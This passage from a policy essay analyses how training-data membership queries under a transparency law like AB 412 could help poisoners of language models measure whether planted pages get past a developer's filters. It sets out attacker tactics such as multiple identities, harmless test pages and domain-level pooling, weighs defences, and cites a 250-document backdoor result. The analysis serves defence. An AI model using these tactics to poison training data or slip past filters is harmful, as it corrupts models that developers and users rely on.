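Fees will rise on 5 January 2027 under a rule that the U.S. Copyright Office published on 18 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026). The Office had first proposed an average increase of 43%. After receiving 81 comments, it decided to keep the cheap single application and reduced some of the planned group fees, according to its *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026), which it sent to Congress in July. Fstoppers' *What the Upcoming Copyright Office Fee Increase Means for Photographers* (2026) reported that the July schedule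 would raise the fee for a group of photographs to $85. That is still only 11 cents per photograph for a full group. Even if the fee for short online works doubled, registering 860 texts would cost only $2,340.

Higher fees would probably deter honest authors before they deterred poisoners. The Authors Guild (2026) told the Copyright Office that its members would be less likely to register their work if the Office raised the fee for registering short online works and abolished the single application. A developer that charged for each answer would have the same problem, because a poisoner with a budget may value an answer more than a blogger does.

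Delay is not much of an obstacle either. Registration can take months, and special handling costs another $800 per claim, but the poisoner has to wait for the developer to train and release the model anyway. AB 412 did not require owners to register a work before the developer trained on it. EFF (2026), the digital rights group that opposed the bill, pointed out that an owner could register a work even after a developer had searched for it. A poisoner could therefore wait until the model's release to decide whether to pay for registration.

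The paper trail is a stronger deterrent. An applicant normally sends the Copyright Office a copy of each text and certifies that the application is correct, and the Office keeps a searchable public record of who owns each work. Under AB 412, the poisoner would also give the developer identity documents, a signature and a list of registration numbers. If the poison later caused harm, investigators could find copies of it at the Copyright Office and the poisoner's name in the developer's files.

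Authors can register works under a pseudonym, and anyone can pay $100 to ask the Copyright Office to remove personal details from a public record. Neither option would have exempted the poisoner from the developer's identity check. A foreign government could still pass that check by using a front company with genuine documents. A manufacturer that had planted praise for its own products might not bother to hide its identity, because the texts would look like ordinary marketing.

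Some poisoners would also have to lie to register. US copyright law requires a human author, so someone who had generated the texts with a language model could not truthfully claim them. The Copyright Office might not notice the lie, but prosecutors could charge the applicant with knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in the application. The Pravda network mostly republishes other outlets' articles, so it could not honestly register them unless the owners transferred the rights.

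Checking registration numbers would not be enough to ensure that askers own the works they ask about. BSA (2026), a software industry group, told the state Senate that these numbers are "almost never found" at any stage of preparing a dataset. The developer would therefore have to search for something else, such as a text or fingerprint supplied by the asker, and confirm that it matched the registered work. Without that check, an attacker could register one harmless essay and use its number to ask about a stranger's page.

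That check is difficult for group registrations, which EFF notes can include little information about the individual items. News websites are especially hard to check because their owners can register updates in bulk by submitting samples instead of the full contents (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026). For other works, the developer could try to get the Office's copy with the owner's permission, but the Office charges $200 an hour to retrieve digital records, with a half-hour minimum. A developer could limit the cost by checking a random sample of each person's works.

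### Evidence from messaging apps

Messaging apps have faced a similar problem for years. When someone installs WhatsApp, the app can send the phone numbers in their address book to a server, which replies with the ones that have accounts. This is called contact discovery. Each number is in effect a membership query about WhatsApp's list of users, and anyone who asks about enough numbers can recover much of the list. This is called enumeration.

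In 2021, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *All the Numbers are US*, reported how far they could get against the limits of three apps.

| App | Limit for each account | Accounts used | Days | US numbers checked | Users found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | About 60,000 numbers a day | 25 | 34 | 50.5 million | 5 million |
| Signal | About 200,000 numbers a day | 100 | 25 | 505 million | 2.5 million |
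| Telegram | 5,000 in total, then 100 a day | 20 | 20 | 100,000 | 908 |

Researchers checked every possible US mobile number on Signal and 10% of them on WhatsApp, but less than 0.02% on Telegram. WhatsApp limited how fast an account could check numbers but apparently not how many it could check in total, and some of the test accounts checked more than 2.8 million. Telegram allowed an account 5,000 numbers at first, then only 100 new ones a day.

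Setting a limit was harder for Signal because it didn't store users' contacts, in order to protect their privacy. Signal therefore couldn't tell whether someone was rechecking the same address book or checking a new list of strangers, and it had to set a high limit so that ordinary users could keep their contacts up to date. It also had an old and a new interface with separate limits, so an attacker could double their speed by using both.

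Hagen and colleagues proposed that Signal's app usually ask only about recent changes to the list of users. If 0.1% of the list changed each day, Signal could make its query limits about 32 times stricter without inconveniencing ordinary users. A developer has an easier task, since its answer about a finished model's training data shouldn't change. It could answer only once for each work and model without any loss to honest askers.

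In response to the findings, WhatsApp improved its detection of large-scale attacks and Signal reduced the number of possible queries, according to Help Net Security's *Mobile messengers expose billions of users to privacy attacks*.

Four years later, however, *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel et al., 2025) reported a much larger enumeration. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the researchers checked 63 billion possible phone numbers and found 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts. They used five accounts and one university server, sent up to 50,000 numbers in each query, and ran up to five sessions at once. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, and together they could check more than 100 million an hour. The researchers did not disguise their activity, and WhatsApp never effectively blocked them, apart from one temporary ban caused by their own mistake.

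The researchers had warned Meta, WhatsApp's owner, about weak limits in September 2024, before they began. Meta closed one of their later reports as "not applicable" and began working closely with them only around the end of August 2025, when they were about to publish. By early October, the researchers had confirmed that new protections were working. WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has asked about over the lifetime of their account. It caps that number and also uses it in machine-learning models to detect people who are copying the list.

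A developer could similarly count how many different works each person has asked about over several years. It should also pay outsiders to test the limit, because WhatsApp's weakness lasted long after the earlier warning.

### Phone numbers and texts

The comparison with messaging apps has an important weakness, because long texts are much harder to guess than phone numbers. The United States has about 506 million possible mobile numbers, while a language model vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Almost all of these sequences are nonsense, but there are still too many plausible paragraphs for anyone to find an unknown one in a developer's private files by trying them all.

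Enumeration would still be possible for text that is already public. Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, and anyone can download it and use it as a list of candidates. With an unrestricted query interface as fast as WhatsApp's was, an attacker could ask about every page in less than a day. The attacker could then use the answers as examples for imitating the developer's filters. Requiring proof of ownership would prevent this, and so would a cap of 5,000 answers per account, because the attacker would need 432,000 accounts to ask about every page.

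But a poisoner needs only 860 answers to compare two ways of planting text. Telegram's initial allowance of 5,000, the strictest of the three limits, would allow five such comparisons from one account. A cap that prevents enumeration can therefore be far too high to stop poisoners from measuring their own success.

Messaging companies also have to accommodate a few very large users. Hagen and colleagues argued that private users have at most 10,000 contacts, but Facebook replied that some businesses legitimately check 200,000. The researchers recommended handling those businesses separately. A developer could do the same for publishers and set a much lower cap for individuals than a messaging app would, since most writers have published far fewer than 10,000 works.

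### Many accounts and suspicious patterns

A poisoner can get around a cap by dividing the questions among several identities. Getting 860 answers would take nine identities if each could ask about 100 works, or 43 if each could ask about 20. The cap therefore works only to the extent that the identity check stops one person from using several identities.

Caps on queries have worked poorly where new accounts are easy to create. Hagen and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook, where a security check appeared after 300 searches for phone numbers. The experimenters still tested about 200,000 numbers in 15 days by creating many fake accounts and searching slowly.

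Requiring identity documents makes each new account harder to get, but registration fees don't add much to the cost. If 43 people each registered 20 short texts, they would pay $65 each, or $2,795 in total. It would be harder to find 43 people willing to claim the texts as their own, or to obtain convincing documents for people who don't exist. A government could probably do this more easily than a lone activist. The developer also couldn't treat every group of owners who share a representative as suspicious, because legitimate agents act for many authors.

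Another defence is to look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Results have been mixed, partly because operators have often failed to look. WhatsApp was already relying on abuse detection in 2017, but researchers in both later studies got past it. Hagen and colleagues describe a project that tracked the online status of 1,000 randomly chosen users for nine months without meeting any countermeasures, though its behaviour was clearly unusual.

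Operators have done better after receiving a specific report. In another experiment, researchers searched eight social networks for about 10 million email addresses and found 1.2 million profiles. Facebook and XING, a professional network, quickly introduced reasonable limits after learning of the experiment. WhatsApp's 2025 protections also held up when Gegenhuber and colleagues retested them. That retest is good evidence that the protections stop fast, large-scale copying, but weaker evidence that they would stop a patient attacker with many accounts.

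Membership queries from a poisoner would be harder to spot than lookups of billions of phone numbers. Suppose 100,000 people use a query interface, 43 of them work for a poisoner, and a detector catches 90% of the 43 while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 39 of the poisoner's people and about 1,000 honest users. If the developer refused everyone the detector flagged, it would turn away about 26 honest users for each person working for the poisoner. Under AB 412, it could also have faced a claim for $1,000 a day from each rights owner it wrongly refused. Having a person read the flagged texts before deciding what to do would be safer.

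### What a query log can reveal

An attacker who asks about planted pages also reveals to the developer which texts interest them, and often where those texts are. The developer can read the texts, search its data for similar ones and remove the poison before training the next model. If a poisoner had posted 6,300 comments and asked about 860, the developer would have a direct lead on about 14% of them. It might find many of the others through repeated phrases or shared usernames.

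A log can also help after an attack. If someone discovers that a model writes gibberish after a particular phrase, the developer can search the log to see who asked about texts containing that phrase. Under AB 412's rules on keeping requests, the log would usually have outlasted the model. But the requests might have contained only registration numbers and fingerprints, and the developer would then have had to find the matching texts in its own data.

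A query log is more likely to expose a poisoner if the poison looks strange. A page that breaks into gibberish after an odd phrase is much easier to recognise than one that praises a car. A cautious attacker might also ask only about harmless test pages. Because a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it, answers about harmless comments would be almost as informative as answers about poisoned ones. The log would then show only that someone had registered an unusual number of harmless comments. Nobody appears to have tested how often a query log would expose a real poisoner.

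The log also puts honest people at risk, because it lists everyone who suspects that the developer used their work, some of whom may be preparing to sue. Besides following limits on reuse like those in AB 412, a developer could reduce this risk by giving its security staff the submitted texts without names and revealing an asker's identity only if they find a text that looks malicious.

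## Noise, coarser answers and cryptographic protocols

A developer can also add random errors to its answers, answer about whole websites instead of single pages, or use cryptography to limit what each side learns. Operators of genetic databases and stolen-password checkers have studied similar methods for answering yes-or-no questions about hidden data. These methods suit training data less well, because an author wants the truth about one book, while a poisoner mostly wants to know what share of many planted pages got in. Random errors can make the answer about the book almost worthless while still letting the poisoner estimate the share.

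### Random errors

The standard way to add errors to a yes-or-no answer comes from surveys. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to reduce the bias from evasive answers to sensitive questions. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a simple version with two coins. The respondent answers truthfully if the first coin lands tails, and lets the second coin decide the answer if it lands heads. The answer is therefore true three times in four, and nobody can be sure that a particular "yes" is true.

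Differential privacy measures how much protection this gives. For a membership query about one work, a method is ε-differentially private if neither answer is more than *e*^ε times as likely in one case (the work is in the data) as in the other (it is not):

P(answer | in the data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(answer | not in the data), and the same with the two cases swapped

A smaller ε means more protection. If a developer flips one answer in four, a "yes" has a probability of 0.75 when the work is in the data and 0.25 when it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

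An honest rights owner would get a false answer a quarter of the time, and a "yes" would be even less reliable. It would only triple the odds that the work is in the data. If one work in ten is in the data, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so a "yes" would be true only 25% of the time. An author could hardly base a lawsuit on that, and a false "yes" might prompt a lawsuit over a book the developer never used. AB 412 required a search designed to produce accurate and complete results, which deliberate errors would probably have violated.

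The errors would also slow down a poisoner. Suppose again that they want to tell a survival rate of 5% from one of 10%. With a quarter of the answers flipped, the share of "yes" answers is 0.25 plus half the true rate, so the poisoner has to tell 27.5% from 30%:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.199 + 0.21) / 0.025² ≈ 5,100

That is 5,100 answers for each group, compared with 430 when all answers are true. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

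| Share of answers flipped | ε | Answers per group to tell 5% from 10% | Chance that a "yes" is true, if one work in ten is in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 430 | 100% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 500 | 92% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 800 | 68% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,300 | 50% |
| 25% | 1.1 | 5,100 | 25% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 38,000 | 14% |

An error rate that most authors might tolerate, such as 1%, barely affects the poisoner. A 25% error rate would make other safeguards more effective. The poisoner would need 103 identities instead of nine under a cap of 100 works per person, and registering the texts in groups would cost about $13,400 instead of $1,170. But at that rate, the answers would have lost most of their value to authors.

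Noise is a much bigger obstacle when very little gets through the filters, because false "yes" answers then far outnumber true ones. Telling a 0.5% pass rate from a 1% pass rate would take about 475,000 answers per group with noise, compared with 4,700 without it. Authors would have the same problem, since fewer than 4% of "yes" answers would be true if one page in eighty were in the data.

Noise would only partly stop a poisoner from picking the better of two websites. With 50 answers per website and rates of 5% and 10%, flipping a quarter of the answers would cut the chance of picking correctly from about 83% to about 61%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

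### Why the errors must stay fixed

If the developer drew a new random error for each query, anyone could ask the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer. With a quarter of the answers flipped, the majority of eleven would be wrong only 3.4% of the time. The developer therefore has to choose the error once for each work and give everyone the same answer. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes a system that collects statistics from users' software and, in the same way, stores a noisy answer and reuses it permanently.

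That is harder for text than for survey answers, because the developer has to decide what counts as the same work. An attacker could ask about each of a page's twenty paragraphs, or about copies with small edits. If each version got its own random error, the attacker could again learn the truth by taking the most common answer. Attaching the error to the stored page would not work for absent pages, which have no stored copy. The developer would have to compare each new query with earlier ones and reuse the old answer when the texts were similar.

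The protection would also weaken with each new model. *RAPPOR* notes that reusing a stored answer gives full protection over time only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. Developers reuse much of their data, so if the errors were independent across five models, an attacker would get five noisy answers to nearly the same question.

Even perfectly fixed errors don't prevent comparisons across many works. Randomised response is useful in surveys because the errors average out. A poisoner who planted 5,000 pages and got 1,400 "yes" answers could subtract the expected false ones:

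(0.28 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.06

The estimated survival rate is 6%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) presents this as a strength of such systems, which can recover overall rates with high precision while protecting each report.

The formal guarantee has the same weakness because it applies to one work, while a filter affects every planted page. The values of ε add up, so 860 answers that depend on the same rule allow a total ε of about 945, which puts effectively no limit on what someone can learn about the rule.

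### Lessons from genetic databases

The best-studied yes-or-no interface to a hidden dataset is the Beacon Project, which the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) created for genetic data. A researcher can query an institution's "beacon" to find out whether any genome the institution holds has a particular DNA letter at a particular position, and the beacon returns "yes" or "no".

The alliance at first judged the privacy risk acceptable. But in 2015, Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante showed that someone who already had part of a person's genome could find out whether that person was in the data. For a beacon with 1,000 people, 5,000 queries were enough. Some beacons hold data only from people with a particular medical condition, so membership reveals a diagnosis.

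The attack relies on rare variants. If a variant has a frequency of *f* in the population, and each of *N* people carries two copies of the relevant stretch of DNA, the chance that at least one of them has the variant is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^(2*N*)

With *f* at one in 10,000 and 1,000 people, this is about 18%. If the target has the variant and is in the beacon, the answer is "yes" unless there is a sequencing error. Three such variants would all get a "yes" by chance about 0.6% of the time.

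In *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*, Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) strengthened the attack by querying the rarest variants first. In a beacon of 251 Europeans, three queries identified every member tested, with a false-positive rate of 5%. An attacker who knew only how common the variants were among East Asians needed 36 queries.

GA4GH's *Beacon Project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing* stressed that the 2015 attack works only in the "currently exceptional scenario" where the attacker already has the genome of the target or a close relative. A poisoner asking about a planted page always has its text, so a similar requirement would not protect training data.

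Raisaro and colleagues also tested three defences.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost to honest researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" only if at least two people have the variant | Largely stopped it | A false "no" for about 40% of variants in the data |
| Hide 15% of the variants that only one person has | Identified at most 35% of members | About 6% fewer true answers |
| Give each user a limited budget for each person in the data | Limited what one user could learn | Accurate for about 2,000 queries, but users must prove their identity and not collude |

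The first defence hides the rare variants that researchers most want to find. In the logs of a similar genetic website, 85% of queries were for variants with a frequency below one in a thousand. Authors have the same problem, since they usually ask about works that are unique to them.

Under the budget defence, each "yes" reduces the budget of everyone in the data who has the variant, and rare variants reduce it more. When a user's queries exhaust a person's budget, the beacon answers that user as if the person were absent. Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *The Portuguese Beacon*, describe the first beacon to use this defence. They simulated researchers asking about random variants and counted the queries before the first person disappeared from the results.

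| People in the beacon | Average accurate queries | Researchers whose first answer was affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

These numbers are far below the 2,000 queries that Raisaro and colleagues reported, partly because the two teams used different queries and budget settings. Oliveira and colleagues also keep their setting secret. They calculate that even with a strict setting, five colluding users who knew it could identify someone. Such a budget would not suit training data, because it limits how certain a user can become about one item. One exact answer about a novel makes its author certain, so her first question would use up the whole budget.

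Researchers have since found attacks that do more than identify one known person. Saleem, Cicek and Sav (2025), in *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, used known correlations between variants to reconstruct the genomes in a simulated beacon of 50 people. On a score that combines missed and false variants, where 100% is perfect, they reached 67% when the beacon reported how common each variant was and 53.4% when it answered only "yes" or "no". They also describe earlier work that compared a beacon's answers before and after someone joined. Any variant whose answer changed from "no" to "yes" had to come from the new member.

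Attackers can also use correlations to recover answers that have been hidden or altered with noise. In *Enabling tradeoffs in privacy and utility in genomic data Beacons*, Venkatesaramani, Wan and colleagues (2023) modelled an attacker who infers a hidden "yes" from the answers for closely linked variants. Pages on the same website are also linked, because a blocklist can remove all of them at once. If a developer refused to answer about one page, answers about other pages on the site could still suggest whether it was in the dataset.

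Beacon operators and developers differ mainly in what they have to hide. A beacon should give researchers information about a group without exposing the people in it. A developer should tell an author about one particular work but hide the pattern across many works, because that pattern reveals the pipeline. Defences that blur individual answers and preserve the overall pattern would therefore make a developer's answers less useful to authors while still revealing the pipeline.

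### Coarser answers

A developer could answer queries about domains instead of pages, as the European Commission encourages. The owner of the bicycle site would learn that the developer had used something from her site, but not whether it was the repair advice. If the site had 200 pages and each had a one-in-eighty chance of inclusion, the answer would be "yes" about 92% of the time. A novelist might learn nothing, because copies of her book are probably on other people's sites.

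Domain answers hide which page got in, but they can be more informative to a poisoner than page answers. Pooled blood tests work on the same principle. If few people have a disease, a laboratory can estimate how common it is with fewer tests by mixing samples. Suppose a poisoner has 100 pages on each domain and wants to tell a survival rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. The chance that at least one page on a domain gets in is:

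- 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%
- 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

These are far enough apart that about 64 domains per group would suffice, compared with 4,700 answers about single pages. That is 128 domains in total, and the Pravda network already has 150. The calculation assumes that pages on a domain pass or fail independently. A blocklist would break that assumption and make the answers less useful for estimating a page's survival rate, but the answers would then reveal which domains the developer had blocked.

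Answers about large collections are safer if they have a high threshold. For example, a developer could tell a publisher only whether at least 1,000 of its works were in the training data. A poisoner with 250 documents in the data, the number that planted a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, would get a "no". If 4% of planted comments reached the training data, a poisoner would have to plant about 25,000 to get a "yes". A newspaper with a million articles would get a "yes" even if only one in eighty, or 12,500, had been included.

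A threshold based on a share of the works would be worse for the newspaper. If the developer answered "yes" only when it had used at least half of a collection, those 12,500 articles would not be enough for a "yes". A fixed number seems to work better, although nobody appears to have tested such a rule on real requests. It could hide the outcome of most poisoning attempts while giving large publishers useful answers, so the fourth premise is doubtful for them. It would not help a novelist with four books. She could join a group request through an authors' organisation, but would learn only that the developer had used many of the group's books.

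If answers are given as ranges, the lowest range should include zero, because "between 1 and 1,000 works" reveals to a poisoner that at least one page got in. Even then, narrower ranges reveal more, much as Saleem and colleagues recovered more from frequencies than from yes-or-no answers.

A developer could also publish answers in delayed batches, for example once a year. A poisoner could still use each batch to compare survival rates across many pages, and could compare two batches to see the effect of a change the developer made between them. If the developer had changed only its quality filter, the changed answers would show which pages the new filter treated differently. The comparison is harder to interpret if the developer has also crawled new pages and changed how it removes duplicates. Because of the delay, some authors would learn about the use of their work too late to negotiate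 a licence.

The safest way to protect the filters is to answer only about the raw crawl. Website owners, including poisoners, would learn little that their server logs don't already show. The answer would be more useful to a novelist whose book had been on a pirate site. She would find out that the developer had copied it, but not whether the model had trained on it.

### Cryptography and stolen passwords

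Cryptography can hide an asker's question from the developer and hide the rest of the dataset from the asker. A familiar example is Have I Been Pwned, a free service that collects passwords from data breaches so that people can avoid using them. Sending the service a password to check would be unsafe, so the user's device turns the password into a hash and, according to the service's *Privacy Policy*, sends only the first five characters of the hash.

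Five characters allow about a million combinations. Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, put the list at 501 million passwords, which is about 480 per combination. The service returns every hash that starts with those five characters, and the device looks for a match. The method is efficient enough for heavy use. Hunt, in *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI*, reports nearly 7,000 searches a second on average.

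The first five characters of a hash can still reveal a lot about what was hashed. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who knew a user's name and those characters of their password's hash. For users with no previously leaked password, the attackers guessed 71% of passwords within 1,000 tries, 12 times the rate without the hash characters. An author who queries a dataset might have a similar problem. If the developer had a catalogue of ten million texts, the first five characters of a text's hash would narrow the author's query to about ten texts.

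This method also reveals too much to the asker. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues point out in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (2019) that an attacker can request every group and assemble the whole list of hashes. Have I Been Pwned does not try to prevent this, because it lets anyone download the list. A closed developer that used the same method would in effect publish a hash of everything in its training data.

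Keyed hashing prevents askers from testing texts against the list on their own. One version works as follows:

1. The developer turns each stored text into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power *b*. The resulting list contains only values of the form *h*^*b*.
2. The author turns her text into a number in the same way, raises it to her own secret power *a*, and sends *h*^*a*.
3. The developer raises this to the power *b* and returns *h*^(*ab*).
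4. The author reverses her own power, which leaves *h*^*b*, and checks whether it is on the list.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers. The developer never sees the author's text, and the author can't test another text without asking again. This is a form of private set intersection, in which two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest.

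Private information retrieval solves a related problem by letting someone fetch one entry from a database without the server learning which one. The simplest way is to download the whole database, which would take about 100 gigabytes at 32 bytes for each of the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's main mix. More sophisticated methods send less data but need more computation. Li and colleagues found in 2019 that existing methods of private set intersection could not practically handle about a billion passwords, which is why password checkers reveal part of the hash first. Matching edited texts would be harder because the two sides would have to compare many small fingerprints for each work.

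None of these methods hides the answer from the person who asked. Li and colleagues define the security goal for the server as revealing at most whether the queried password is on the list. Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who want to confirm that the service knows about a breach they already have, and even suggest that making such information public could be useful. This is reasonable for a password checker, but a poisoner asking about their own planted pages wants that confirmation.

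Thomas and colleagues slowed guessing by requiring at least a second of computation for each query. This would seriously hinder enumeration. At one second per query, asking about all 2.16 billion pages in a Common Crawl snapshot would take one processor about 68 years, or a thousand processors about 25 days. But a poisoner could make 860 queries in under 15 minutes.

Hiding the question could make poisoning easier, because the developer could no longer use its query log to find poisoned pages or easily check that the asker owned the text. The developer would have to rely more on identity checks and query caps for anyone who used private queries. Such queries are most useful to someone who has an unpublished manuscript or is secretly planning to sue.

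### Published fingerprints

A Bloom filter like the one behind Data Portraits protects the asker better than the developer. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) describe the protection for the underlying text as "Better Than Nothing", a phrase from earlier research. This protection is weak against someone who can list the likely contents.

Marone and Van Durme make unknown text harder to guess by storing only 50-character runs that do not overlap. If the table stored every 50-character run in a document, an attacker who knew one run could drop its first character, try about a hundred possible characters at the end, and keep the one that matched. By repeating this, they could reconstruct the document one character at a time. Without overlapping runs, the attacker has to guess the next 50 characters all at once, which is nearly impossible for random characters but much easier for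 a standard contract or a well-known poem.

A poisoner wrote the page and could test it on their own computer, so they don't have to guess. The table for the Pile gives a false match about once in a thousand checks, and a page of 2,000 characters contains about 40 stored runs. Even if a quarter of absent runs matched by mistake, an absent page would almost never match on every run. The developer therefore couldn't protect the pipeline by making the table less accurate.

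A keyed table would prevent this offline testing because people would need the developer's help with each lookup. The developer could then limit the number of lookups, but it would be running a query interface again.

### Intermediaries and inspection rooms

A trusted intermediary, such as a library or an authors' organisation, could answer queries on the developer's behalf. It would hold a searchable copy of the data or its fingerprints, check who owned each work, and keep the asker's name from the developer. If it served several developers, it might notice someone asking about the same unusual pages in each developer's data. But the copy would be another target for thieves, and a poisoner with valid proof of ownership could still get an answer about their own text.

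Courts can impose much stricter conditions. In copyright cases, OpenAI has let opposing lawyers and experts search its training data on secured computers without internet access. Court orders can restrict what these people tell their clients, so a rights owner may learn enough to pursue a claim without receiving a list of which pages passed the filters. A poisoner would have to bring a credible lawsuit, answer questions under oath and hope the results became public.

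Such inspections are slow and expensive, and the person searching still depends on the developer. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* told a federal court that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the results, apparently by accident. A newspaper can afford to repeat such a search, but the owner of the bicycle site could not afford even one. Inspection rooms are therefore good evidence against the fourth premise only for wealthy rights owners, not for most people who write online.

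### Checking that the answers are honest

Every method so far assumes that the developer answers truthfully, apart from any deliberate noise. A developer could publish a short cryptographic code computed from its list of training documents, then prove that each answer matches that list. This would make it harder for the developer to change its answers later, and two people who asked about the same text would get consistent answers. However, the list might still omit a pirated library.

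Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check whether a model really came from the data its developer names. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and copies of the model saved at regular points during training. The auditor then looks for signs that the record is false:

- **Retraining:** The auditor repeats a few short stretches of training and checks that each leads to roughly the next saved copy.
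- **Memorisation:** A model usually predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor checks that this improvement appears at the right point for each batch of data.
- **Fixed order:** The developer commits in advance to a random starting point and data order, which makes it harder to invent a false history that ends in the same model.

The memorisation test can also estimate how much of a listed batch the developer secretly skipped. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training, and they caught all the known attacks on earlier methods of this kind. However, Choi and colleagues do not offer a mathematical guarantee, and the auditor must see both the data and the model. They leave keeping these confidential to later work.

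These checks are best at catching large lies. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient auditor is almost certain to miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few items. An audit might reveal that a developer had left millions of pirated books off its list, but it would probably not help a novelist who suspected the developer of lying about her book.

Proving that answers are honest would not reduce what a poisoner learns from them. It would also remove one possible defence, because a developer that recognised a poisoned page in a query could no longer mislead the poisoner about whether the page was in the dataset.
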